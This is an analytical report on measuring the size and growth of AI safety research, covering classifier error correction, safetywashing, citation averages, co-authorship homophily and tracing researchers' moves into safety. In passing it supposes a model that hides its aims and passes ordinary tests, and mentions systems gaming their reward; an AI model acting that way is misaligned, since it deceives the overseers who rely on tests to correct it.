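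Some entries are less certain than they look. ETO's definition includes alignment with human values, but papers that stress gains on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) are less likely to qualify, so a typical preference paper, which reports such gains, may not qualify. The image paper should fall outside the Tracker's safety class. But adversarial robustness was the Tracker's largest safety subdomain from 2020 to 2022, when few papers were about chatbots, so the Tracker's model may have classified some image papers as safety.

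Whether Silva and Oduro's count includes the preference paper depends on its abstract. Their second stage kept a paper only if safety was at least as important as its other goals. An abstract that begins by discussing harmful outputs would probably pass, while one that describes the same method as a way to make chatbots more helpful might not.

### When a keyword means something else

Many words that safety researchers use have other meanings in machine learning. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical scans. In statistics, a "robust" estimate is one that a few extreme data points barely affect. "Bias" can mean prejudice, a systematic error in an estimate, or a number that a neural network adds to a weighted sum. Chalkidis and Søgaard warn against "bias" as a keyword for this reason, and Silva and Oduro cite the ambiguity of both "bias" and "alignment" as a reason for using a language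 model instead of keywords.

Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety keywords include "phase transitions", "testing" and "validation", which can appear in papers on almost anything. They tested the list on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 91%. That figure is probably too high, because the safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

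They also measured a false-positive rate of 41.3% for the safety keywords, but this can't be the rate for machine-learning papers in general, because only 1,970 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers in their data (13%) matched any safety or ethics keyword. Perhaps they counted ethics papers that matched safety keywords as false positives, in which case the 41.3% would be 62 papers out of 150.

Because of the high rate, Roytburg and Miller had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every paper that matched. It removed nearly half of them overall, but it kept 602 of 613 papers from ICLR and only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS. The two conferences cover much the same subjects, so the filtering probably caused the difference.

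Roytburg and Miller then judged 120 of the model's decisions by hand. One annotator agreed with the model on 109 of them and the other on 113, but the sample included no ICLR papers. The annotators agreed with each other on 111 of the 120 decisions, which is exactly 92.5%. Roytburg and Miller report this agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but the figure appears to be raw agreement, without the correction for chance.

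A public tracker of topics at eight machine-learning and computer-vision conferences puts adversarial robustness at an unusually high 25.0% of NeurIPS papers, compared with 15.0% at ICML and 11.1% at ICLR. Part of the reason may be that "adversarial" also describes a common way of generating images, in which two networks compete. But the sample size is a bigger problem. Every percentage in the tracker's NeurIPS column corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 68, so the 25% probably represents 17 papers from a conference that accepts thousands a year.

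### Two sets of labels for the same papers

Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage classes with Roytburg and Miller's labels for the papers they could match by title. This comparison gives the most direct evidence on how much definitions matter. Each row below covers one of Roytburg and Miller's labels and shows how Silva and Oduro classified the papers with that label.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
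|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety can include the reliability class, which would raise the overlap in the first row from 27% to 58%. Those 31 percentage points of disagreement come from different definitions of safety, not from a mistake on either side.

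The 32% in general machine learning, about 600 papers, are harder to explain by differing definitions of safety. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety words in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, where a system avoids actions that its training data barely cover. If they are right, Roytburg and Miller's filters let in many papers that are not about safety under any definition. But Silva and Oduro's model may have missed a safety purpose that a reader would have noticed. Having people read a hundred of these papers would help settle the question.

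The two projects disagree most at the conferences that publish the most safety research. They agreed on 97% of papers at the ethics conference FAccT but only 37% at NeurIPS.

The broader set also leaves out much of the narrower one. Silva and Oduro's safety class had 3,172 candidates, and about 680 of the matched papers were among them. The missing 2025 proceedings explain part of the gap, but roughly 1,600 of the candidates date from 2024 or earlier. Roytburg and Miller's dataset contains at most about half of those 1,600, even after allowing for the fifth of its papers without a title match. A count with a broad definition can therefore miss many frontier papers, for instance because their abstracts contain none of its keywords.

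### Correcting for classifier error

Anyone who knows a classifier's error rates can estimate the true share by rearranging the earlier formula for the measured, or observed, share:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = false-positive rate + true share × (recall − false-positive rate)

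Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing then gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The Tracker's shares of 1.0% for 2022 and 8.3% for 2026 show how this works. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives no error rates, so the rates below are assumptions, including a recall of 80% throughout.

| Case | Observed share | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
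|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 2026, same error rate | 8.3% | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| 2026, higher error rate | 8.3% | 3% | 6.9% |

If the error rates stayed the same, the true share grew about 11-fold while the observed share grew 8.3-fold, because false positives inflated the small early share proportionally more than the larger later one.

The higher false-positive rate assumed for 2026 allows for papers on language models that use safety vocabulary but aren't about safety. At that rate, the true share grew about 8-fold. A tenfold increase in the false-positive rate would therefore lower the estimate of growth considerably, but most of the growth would remain.

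Changes in recall would also affect the growth figure. If the classifier found 60% of safety papers in 2022 and 80% in 2026, with a false-positive rate of 0.3% in both years, growth would be a little under 9-fold.

Checking the Tracker's public labels could distinguish between the two 2026 cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 30 of the 999 papers labelled as safety would be mislabelled, and at 3% about 340 would be. A random sample of 100 of these papers would therefore contain about 3 mistakes or about 34, a large enough difference to detect if the readers agreed on what counts as safety.

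The correction becomes unreliable when the observed share is close to the false-positive rate. Under the same assumptions, it reduces the Tracker's 2019 share from 0.33% to 0.04%, which implies growth of about 240-fold by 2026. A slightly higher false-positive rate would make the corrected 2019 share negative. This is another reason not to measure growth from 2019.

### Relabelling

The correction assumes that each paper has a true class, but under a definition based on subject matter, relabelled work can count as safety without being misclassified. Suppose a researcher has spent years making language models follow instructions more accurately and starts calling this alignment. The new description may be accurate, and their papers may meet the frontier definition, even though their work hasn't changed.

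The trends give some indirect evidence that researchers have relabelled work or moved between neighbouring subjects. From 2022 to 2025, the Tracker's frontier share rose by about 5 percentage points, while Chalkidis and Søgaard's share rose by about 3 points and Stanford HAI's share for responsible AI stayed roughly flat. If the wider categories contained all the frontier papers, the other work in them must have shrunk as a share of the field. But the wider counts miss some frontier papers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

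A count could exclude relabelled work by considering why each paper was written. Riedel and Deibel did this for *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, but their list favoured safety organisations. A commenter noted that about half of the DeepMind papers on the list covered almost the same topics as outside work that the list omitted.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set aside the question of motive and asked whether progress on safety benchmarks differs from general progress in AI. They define safetywashing as presenting a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a system's other properties. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its better scores on a safety benchmark as an advance in safety.

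They tested for this in three steps:

1. They collected scores for 26 chatbots on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% that they were unrelated.

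Scores on two benchmarks of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous chatbots. These figures are similar to the average correlation between the benchmarks of general capability themselves, which was 67.5%.

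Results varied widely across other kinds of safety benchmark. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's forum post about the paper, around half of the benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, correlated highly with capability. Tests of bias had a relatively low correlation. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of dangerous knowledge about weapons.

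Critics in the discussion of the post objected that the correlations describe past practice. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. They also argued that developers could change a benchmark's correlation by removing dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, and that a researcher could lower one by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that larger models will not solve.

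The other objection was that a correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If the weakest model scores 90 on a safety benchmark, the strongest scores 91, and the rest fall in order between them, the correlation is perfect, but nobody could present a one-point gain as a great advance. One of the authors largely accepted this point too.

The sample of 26 chatbots also limits the precision of the results. If it were an independent random sample, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation would run from about 31% to 81%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low, so the true correlation could be low or high. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because several of the models come from the same developers.

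These findings show that researchers and companies could easily pass off general progress as safety research. They don't show how often this happens, since Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks and did not classify papers. A paper can also make a real contribution to safety while using a benchmark whose scores correlate with general capability. Silva and Oduro's count omits *Safetywashing* itself because they exclude the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track, where it appeared.

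Someone could estimate how much wording matters by removing the sentences about motivation from a sample of abstracts and classifying the abstracts again. If many papers no longer counted as safety papers, the labels would depend heavily on how authors present their work. The test would not show which authors would have done the same research anyway.

### Should preference training and interpretability count?

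The safety share depends heavily on whether a count includes interpretability and alignment training (which includes preference training), two subjects whose place in the field is disputed. Together they make up 48% of the Tracker's safety papers and 53% of Silva and Oduro's.

| Papers included | Tracker's share, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| All safety papers | 4.2% |
| Without alignment training | 3.4% |
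| Without interpretability | 3.0% |
| Without either | 2.2% |

Those who would count preference training as safety research argue that a very capable system can still pursue the wrong goal. It may follow an instruction literally and sacrifice something its users care about but forgot to mention. In an unfamiliar situation, it may keep its abilities but lose the goal its developers intended. Training on human preferences is one way to direct such a system, so on this view it differs from making the system more intelligent.

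Critics object to counting preference training as safety research because people prefer competent answers, so training a model to satisfy them rewards general ability. Much of the work helps companies produce better summaries or computer code. People also prefer some things that harm them, so a system that satisfies their preferences could be addictive or manipulative. Ren and colleagues set out arguments like these on both sides and consider them all unreliable guides to research priorities. Their own measurements on common benchmarks support the critics, but provide little evidence about rare failures that those benchmarks don't test.

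An earlier study of safety research had a related problem with reward learning, in which a system infers its goals from people's behaviour or judgements. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, some of the work in that category was robotics unrelated to deep learning, and the category fitted less clearly under safety than the others.

The argument for counting interpretability as safety research is that behaviour alone may not reveal what a model is trying to do. A model that hid its aims would pass ordinary tests, and researchers might discover the problem only by examining its internal workings. Silva and Oduro therefore count research that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it uses very small models. They classify explanations meant for the people affected by a decision as ethics.

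However, many researchers study the insides of models out of scientific curiosity or to improve performance. Their discoveries might help safety researchers one day, but so might discoveries in statistics or computer hardware. If possible usefulness were enough to make a paper count as safety research, the category would have no clear limit. A stricter rule would count only papers that use interpretability to find or fix a dangerous behaviour, but it would exclude much of the basic research that such work depends on.

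Interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted for 2020 and 33% for 2025. Leaving them out lowers the 2025 share of safety papers from 6.4% to 4.3%, but raises the growth since 2020 from about 13-fold to 20-fold. The 20-fold figure is even less certain than the 13-fold one because it starts from only 15 papers.

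## What citations and co-authorship show

A count gives every safety paper the same weight, whether hundreds of researchers build on it or hardly anyone reads it. Citations give some idea of how much other researchers use a paper, and co-authorship shows who works with whom. Both are easier to misread than a count, but they seem more relevant to what funders wanted to know, which is whether safety research was reaching people outside a small community.

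### Why safety articles have more citations on average

Safety articles published from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, according to ETO. In ETO's previous edition, which covered 2017–2022, the averages were 33 and 16. Safety research may have more influence than its small share of the literature suggests, but these averages alone don't establish that.

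A few highly cited papers can raise the mean well above the median (the middle value when papers are ranked by citations). Ma and colleagues found that ICLR papers had a mean of 230 citations but a median of only 35. The two measures can also rank conferences differently. NAACL papers had a higher mean than ACL papers (163 against 98) but a lower median (26 against 32).

Two invented sets of ten papers reproduce ETO's averages:

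| | Citations of each paper | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 247 | 28 | 4 |
| Other AI papers | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 26, 30 | 16 | 15 |

The safety papers have the higher mean citation count because of one famous paper. A randomly chosen safety paper usually has fewer citations than a randomly chosen paper from the other set.

ETO doesn't publish medians, but it gives separate figures for the most-cited 10% of each year's articles, so we can calculate averages without those articles. American authors' 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 48.1 citations, or about 569,000 in total. The 1,643 articles in the top-cited 10% had about 387,000 of these, so 14% of the articles had 68% of the citations. The other 10,186 averaged 17.9. The table below shows the same calculation for two more countries and for AI research as a whole,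 using ETO's pages on AI safety and artificial intelligence.

| Authors' country | Safety, all articles | AI, all articles | Safety, without top-cited | AI, without top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |

Safety articles stay ahead in all three countries, so a few famous papers can't fully explain their lead. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the calculation removes a larger fraction of the AI articles than of the safety articles, which biases the comparison in favor of safety. For China, the fractions are almost equal, and safety articles still lead by about two-thirds.

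A more likely explanation is that safety articles come from different people and places. Safety makes up a larger share of the papers at the main conferences than of the applied work that ETO also counts, and main-conference papers are often highly cited. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles and 14% of AI articles. Authors in India, whose AI articles average 11.4 citations, contributed to 4% of safety articles and 10% of AI articles.

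Comparing articles from the same organisation removes some of these differences and much of safety's lead. At five large companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, safety articles averaged fewer citations than the company's AI articles overall (70.5 against 112.2 at Meta). At four others, including Amazon and Alibaba, safety articles averaged more. Some of these averages are based on fewer than 100 safety articles, but they give little support to the idea that researchers get more citations by working on safety.

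### Comparing papers of the same age and subject

Papers also need time to collect citations. Suppose papers on every subject have 10 citations after one year and 40 after five. A subject with equal numbers of one-year-old and five-year-old papers will average 25, while a fast-growing subject with four one-year-old papers for every five-year-old one will average 16. Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, so its papers are younger on average, and the raw comparison probably understates how often researchers cite them. The safety average may have fallen from 33 to 28 between editions for the same reason, since the later edition dropped 2017 and added 2023, when an unusually large number of safety papers appeared.

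The standard correction is to normalise, which means dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

normalised citations = a paper's citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A 2019 paper with 60 citations scores 1.5 if the average for its field and year is 40. A 2023 paper with 12 citations scores 2.0 if the average is 6, so it is cited more relative to other papers from its field and year, even though it has a fifth as many citations as the 2019 paper.

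When citation counts are normalised by year and field, the choice of field can decide the result. If the field is all of AI, a safety paper about chatbots scores higher because chatbots are a popular topic. If the field is safety research, the average safety paper scores exactly 1, whatever its influence elsewhere. ETO groups articles that cite each other unusually often into nearly 92,000 clusters, and normalising within clusters that small would cause much the same problem wherever a cluster consisted mostly of safety papers. Comparing safety papers about language models with other papers about language models from the same year would be more informative. Counting how many of the safety papers are in the most-cited tenth of that group would also prevent one famous paper from dominating the result.

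### Why authors cite a safety paper

Even a well-normalised score counts all citations equally. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 authors from many fields about 17,154 citations in their own papers. Respondents reported that 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. These works were disproportionately papers that few others cited. Respondents tended to find highly cited papers earlier in a project and to read them more closely.

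Status accounted for part of this. When the survey showed respondents that a paper had few citations, they thought less of its quality. An early lead in citations can therefore bring more citations, and a safety paper by well-known people may end up with more than an equally good one by newcomers.

Authors might cite a safety paper for several reasons:

- They use its method, for example by running its test on their own model.
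- They name it as a motivation, often in an opening sentence about why safe AI matters, before turning to something else.
- They continue its research programme by working on a problem it set out.

All three add one to the citation count, but continuing the programme is the closest to what people usually mean by joining a field. Using a method may also come close if the authors keep using it for safety.

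The difference matters most for papers that set out an agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, is one of the founding documents of technical safety research. It describes five problems: harmful side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision of work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploration that causes damage, and failure when conditions differ from those in training. An undated personal blog post, *concrete problems in ai safety*, reports that the paper had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar.

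Papers cite the agenda for many reasons, so 3,661 citations don't mean 3,661 new researchers in the field. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, cite it to re-examine it. They take three of its problems, find a real case that fits each description, and look for aspects of the case that existing frameworks neglect. Roytburg and Miller cite it as part of the field's history. The agenda itself cites a *Nature* paper on the game of Go and an item about running arbitrary code inside *Super Mario World*, but citing them isn't evidence of having taken up either subject.

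The number of citations also differs from the number of people. A researcher who cites the agenda in ten papers adds ten citations, and a paper with eight authors adds only one. Rising citations, like rising counts of safety papers, may reflect only a growing literature.

Citation counts can also miss people who enter the field. Someone who starts working on reward hacking today may cite only recent papers on the subject, because the idea has become common knowledge. For the same reason, a completely successful research agenda could in principle lose citations while its field grew.

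Reading the citing papers would help show why they cite the agenda, although no published study seems to have sorted the citations by purpose. A small random sample would be enough. If 40 of 200 papers continued the programme, the estimate would be 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. Whoever read the papers would still have to check each author's earlier work, since people already in the field also cite its founding documents.

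### Roytburg and Miller's map of collaborations

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They measured co-authorship rather than citations, partly because citations are a noisy signal. They started with 102,329 papers and filtered them using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score was the number of its safety keywords divided by the number of all its matching keywords. A score of 1 meant the paper was pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Authors were scored the same way, using all their papers. The co-authorship network linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78% who had only one paper.

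Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of the links joined two authors from the same community, a tendency network researchers call homophily. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. They interpret the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, and they describe the two communities as deeply insular.

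Their own table of authors doesn't fit this interpretation:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |

Just over half of the people in the network had matched keywords from both subjects, so the 83.1% depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated them.

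### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled mixed authors when calculating homophily, but their percentages imply that the calculation had no third category. For every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, the 73.5% figure for safety implies about 277 links within safety, and the 68.2% figure for ethics implies about 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a community, or 83.1%, which is exactly the overall figure. The same arithmetic reproduces the overall figure to within a tenth of a percentage point in each of four tests in which they removed the best-connected authors.

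To get this result, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps according to which keywords were more common in that author's papers. If they had left mixed authors out, there would be no links between the communities and homophily would be 100%, because someone with only pure safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers.

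Every link between the communities therefore involves at least one person who has done both kinds of work. Many links within a community may also involve such people. Someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers would probably count as a safety author, and their collaborations with other safety authors would count as evidence of insularity.

The 83.1% should also be compared with the roughly 51% of links that would have fallen within a community if authors on the two sides had formed them at random. Roytburg and Miller made a similar comparison by shuffling the labels among authors, and found the real figure far higher than chance would produce. But shuffling gives too low a baseline, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. For example, when two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label.

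Suppose that everyone has written three papers, that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and that authors take the label that most of their papers have. Two authors will have the same label 62.5% of the time if they share one paper and 75% of the time if they share two, even though nobody prefers either community. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and recalculate the authors' labels.

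On the other hand, the 51% overstates how many people work in both fields. One stray keyword could make an author mixed, and the two keyword lists overlap in meaning. "AI transparency" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so a single paper on explaining a model's decisions could match both. Writing more papers also gives an author more chances to become mixed. If authors had drawn their papers at random from the whole set, about 59% of those with two papers would have been mixed, and about 81% of those with three. The actual 51% for everyone with two or more papers suggests that people tend to stay in one field, though the fields look much less separate than "deeply insular" implies.

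### Whether a few people hold the communities together

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between safety and ethics are fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between people on opposite sides and counted how many chains passed through the best-connected authors. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors:

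| Share of safety–ethics chains passing through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels (middle column), the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains. The 1.7-percentage-point difference from the result with the real labels is statistically significant but small. Nearly all the concentration comes from a few people with very many co-authors, who would connect any two groups in the network.

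The most dramatic sign of fragility appeared when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of chains passing through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. The same removal also reduced the share to zero in versions of the network with shuffled labels and with rewired links.

Their figures on distance give better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%, while for pairs of safety authors it was 23.6%. The ethics network is sparse overall, so some of the distance between the fields has little to do with safety. At seven links, the gap between cross-community pairs and the average for pairs within a community was no longer statistically significant.

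Roytburg and Miller also built a network linking papers that share an author. More than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. People who write about safety therefore often write about ethics too, at least as the keywords define the two subjects. The network pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether these authors moved from ethics to safety, moved the other way or worked on both throughout.

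### Shared problems without shared papers

Researchers can work on the same problem without working together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 3,550 papers but did not examine co-authorship. Their 1,770 ethics papers were the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. They took the other 1,780, on safety, from their earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and various individual researchers.

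One researcher read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of possible remedies. The researcher did this once with categories designed for the paper's own field, ethics or safety, and once with the categories of both fields. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or a safety paper that fitted an ethics one, was a sign of overlap.

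Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- models that people cannot interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about data
- data that change after training
- malicious use

They also describe at least five areas where the remedies overlap, including methods for learning human values and for resisting attacks.

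Some of these shared categories are very broad. In work on explainability, ethics researchers often want an explanation that helps someone challenge a decision, such as a refused loan, while safety researchers want to understand and control a model's internal workings. A paper of one kind can be of little use to researchers doing the other. Safety researchers also almost never involve the affected public in their studies, and ethics researchers do not study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

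Some of the overlap may come from how the two sets were built. Every paper at AIES or FAccT counted as ethics, so a paper on jailbreaking at one of those conferences would appear as an ethics paper with a safety concern. Only one person assigned the categories, and the study reports no check by a second reader.

Even so, its results are compatible with Roytburg and Miller's. Two groups can study misuse or explainability for different reasons, publish at different conferences and rarely write papers together. A new safety paper on either subject might therefore come from someone who has studied it for years as an ethics problem.

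Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of titles and abstracts by computer and found that the two fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. They take this as a possible sign of convergence, but point out that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Comparing the trends before and after ChatGPT's release would help separate the two explanations.

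## Whether established researchers moved into safety work

Citations and co-authorship don't show where the people who write safety papers came from. Finding out would require tracing each author's publications from several years before their first safety paper to several years after it. No study from 2026 or earlier appears to have done this for AI safety. The existing indirect evidence includes the number of safety papers each author has written, studies of researchers who changed subject in other sciences, and headcounts of people employed in safety.

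### Four sources of growth

The number of safety papers can rise for four reasons:

- Established researchers switch to safety from another subject.
- New researchers, mostly doctoral students, start their careers in safety.
- People already in the field publish more, or submit to conferences what they would once have posted on a forum.
- Researchers relabel work they would have done anyway.

Only switching is migration. Suppose that the number of safety papers rises from 100 a year to 300. The extra 200 could break down in any of these ways:

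| Source of the extra papers | Mostly switching | Mostly new researchers | Mostly relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researchers who switch | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| New researchers | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| Existing safety researchers | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Relabelling | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |

All three columns have the same yearly totals, but only the first shows the result that a funder hoping to attract established researchers would want. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help distinguish the three cases, because the totals give one equation with four unknowns.

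The number of papers on some topics has grown much faster than the number of researchers plausibly could have. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from documented events, counts 25 preprints in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known kind of preference training. It attributes the increase to the method becoming standard practice in machine learning. Most of the 2025 papers probably came from people using the standard technique to improve chatbots.

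A single paper can also come from both new and established researchers, as when a new student writes a safety paper with a professor who used to work on computer vision. In machine learning, the first author is often a student who did most of the work, and the last author is often the head of the research group. Counting only first authors would therefore give more weight to newcomers, and counting only last authors would give more to established researchers. Dividing the credit equally among all authors is a reasonable compromise, though it gives a co-author who read one draft as much credit as the student.

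### How author histories could separate them

The measurement needs every paper by each author, including those on other subjects:

1. Collect the full publication lists of everyone who has written a safety paper.
2. Match names across years, so that each list belongs to one person.
3. Classify all the papers with the same definition of safety.
4. Divide the years into periods and calculate each author's safety share in each period, as one would for a conference.

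Deciding who has migrated then takes three rules. One possible set would be:

- **Earlier record:** at least five papers in the first period, with a safety share below 10%.
- **Entry:** at least two safety papers in the second period, with a safety share of at least 30%.
- **Persistence:** a safety share of at least 30% in the third period too.

The entry rule needs to set a minimum number of safety papers as well as a minimum share of the researcher's output. Someone who writes one safety paper out of ten, and later one out of two, goes from 10% to 50% without doing any more safety research.

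### Five invented researchers

Here are the publication records of five invented researchers, given as safety papers out of all papers. To keep the example simple, no two of them have written a paper together.

| Researcher | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 0 of 10 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Banda | 0 of 25 | 7 of 30 (23%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Chen | no papers | 3 of 3 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
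| Dahl | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Evans | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

Together they wrote 6 safety papers in the first period and 39 in the last. Under the rules above, only Ruiz counts as a migrant. Chen is a new researcher, and Dahl was already in the field and doubled her output. Evans worked on safety for a few years and then left. Banda runs a large group that now does some safety research, but his safety share never reaches 30%.

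Banda nevertheless added more safety papers than Ruiz did, so the threshold matters a great deal:

| Minimum safety share | Periods in which it applies | Migrants | Their part of the 33 extra papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | both later periods | nobody | 0% |
| 30% | both later periods | Ruiz | 18% |
| 20% | both later periods | Ruiz and Banda | 48% |
| 20% | 2020–2022 only | Ruiz, Banda and Evans | 48% |

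With the same five records, migration explains anywhere from none to almost half of the growth, depending on the threshold. None of these thresholds is correct. A funder who wants people to devote their careers to safety would choose a high one, while one who wants well-equipped university groups to take some interest might accept a threshold that counts Banda. A study would do best to publish results for several thresholds, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice.

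The records also can't show whether Ruiz changed her research or only relabelled it. Checking this would require comparing her earlier and later papers, for instance to see whether they use the same methods and cite the same work.

The table can also misclassify people who wrote about safety on forums before publishing formally. If Chen had been writing about alignment on a forum since 2016, her three conference papers from 2020–2022 would make her look like a newcomer in the table, even though she was already a safety researcher. Linking forum accounts to publications would fix this for people who post under their own names, but many forum writers use pseudonyms.

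### Mistakes in names and labels

Research databases identify authors partly by name and can mistakenly merge two people into one record or split one person between two records.

Suppose a database merges Chen with another researcher of the same name, who wrote nine papers on databases in 2017–2019 and then stopped publishing. Chen now seems to have had an established career before moving completely into safety. Under the 30% rules there are two migrants, who account for 39% of the extra papers. Suppose instead that the database splits Ruiz's record when she changes university in 2020. Her ten earlier papers disappear from her history, so she looks like a new researcher. If both mistakes happen at once, the study reports the correct number of migrants, one, but identifies Chen instead of Ruiz.

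Even a small error rate can matter, because migrants may be rare. Suppose 10,000 people have written safety papers and 300 of them are real migrants. Suppose also that the database has wrongly merged 400 of their records, or 4%, with other people's. If a quarter of those merged records combine a newcomer to safety with an older researcher in another subject, they add 100 false migrants, and the estimate is a third too high.

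Mislabelled papers mostly affect researchers who publish a lot. If a researcher has written 50 papers, none of them about safety, and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 3% with independent errors, there is a 78% chance that it labels at least one of the papers as safety and a 44% chance that it labels at least two. A rule that required only two safety papers would therefore wrongly count many prolific researchers as having moved into safety. A minimum share of 30% prevents this, because the classifier would have to mislabel 15 of the 50 papers.

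In Silva and Oduro's count, 59% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2025 alone. Many of their authors may have written their first safety paper that year, and it is too early to know whether they will keep working on safety. Because the data begin in 2020, they also don't show the earlier work of someone who spent the 2010s on computer vision and switched to safety in 2020.

A small study could avoid most of these problems by drawing 200 names at random from the author lists of the Tracker's 2025 safety papers and checking each person's publication list and CV by hand. If 60 of them had an established record in another subject, the estimate would be 30%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Checking the same people again in 2028 would show how many had stayed in safety work.

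### Authors with a single paper

Roytburg and Miller's network data come closest to an author-level record of the field. Only 4,564 (22%) of their 20,690 safety and ethics authors had two or more papers.

In their breakdown by subject, 13,426 people had at least one paper that touched on safety, counting both the pure safety authors and the mixed ones. Between 1,233 and 3,561 of them (9% to 27%) had at least two such papers. The range is wide because a mixed author with two papers may have written one on safety and one on ethics.

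Some people with only one paper in the dataset surely wrote it and moved on. A paper's authors can include an engineer who ran the experiments, a student who then left research, or a colleague who supplied the data. But an author might have only one paper in the dataset for several other reasons, so the count alone doesn't show that most of them moved on.

Many researchers with only one safety paper in the dataset had little time to publish a second. The dataset leaves out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, so someone whose first safety paper appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024 had less than a year to publish again, and at fewer conferences. Their next paper may also have appeared in a journal or as a preprint, neither of which the dataset includes.

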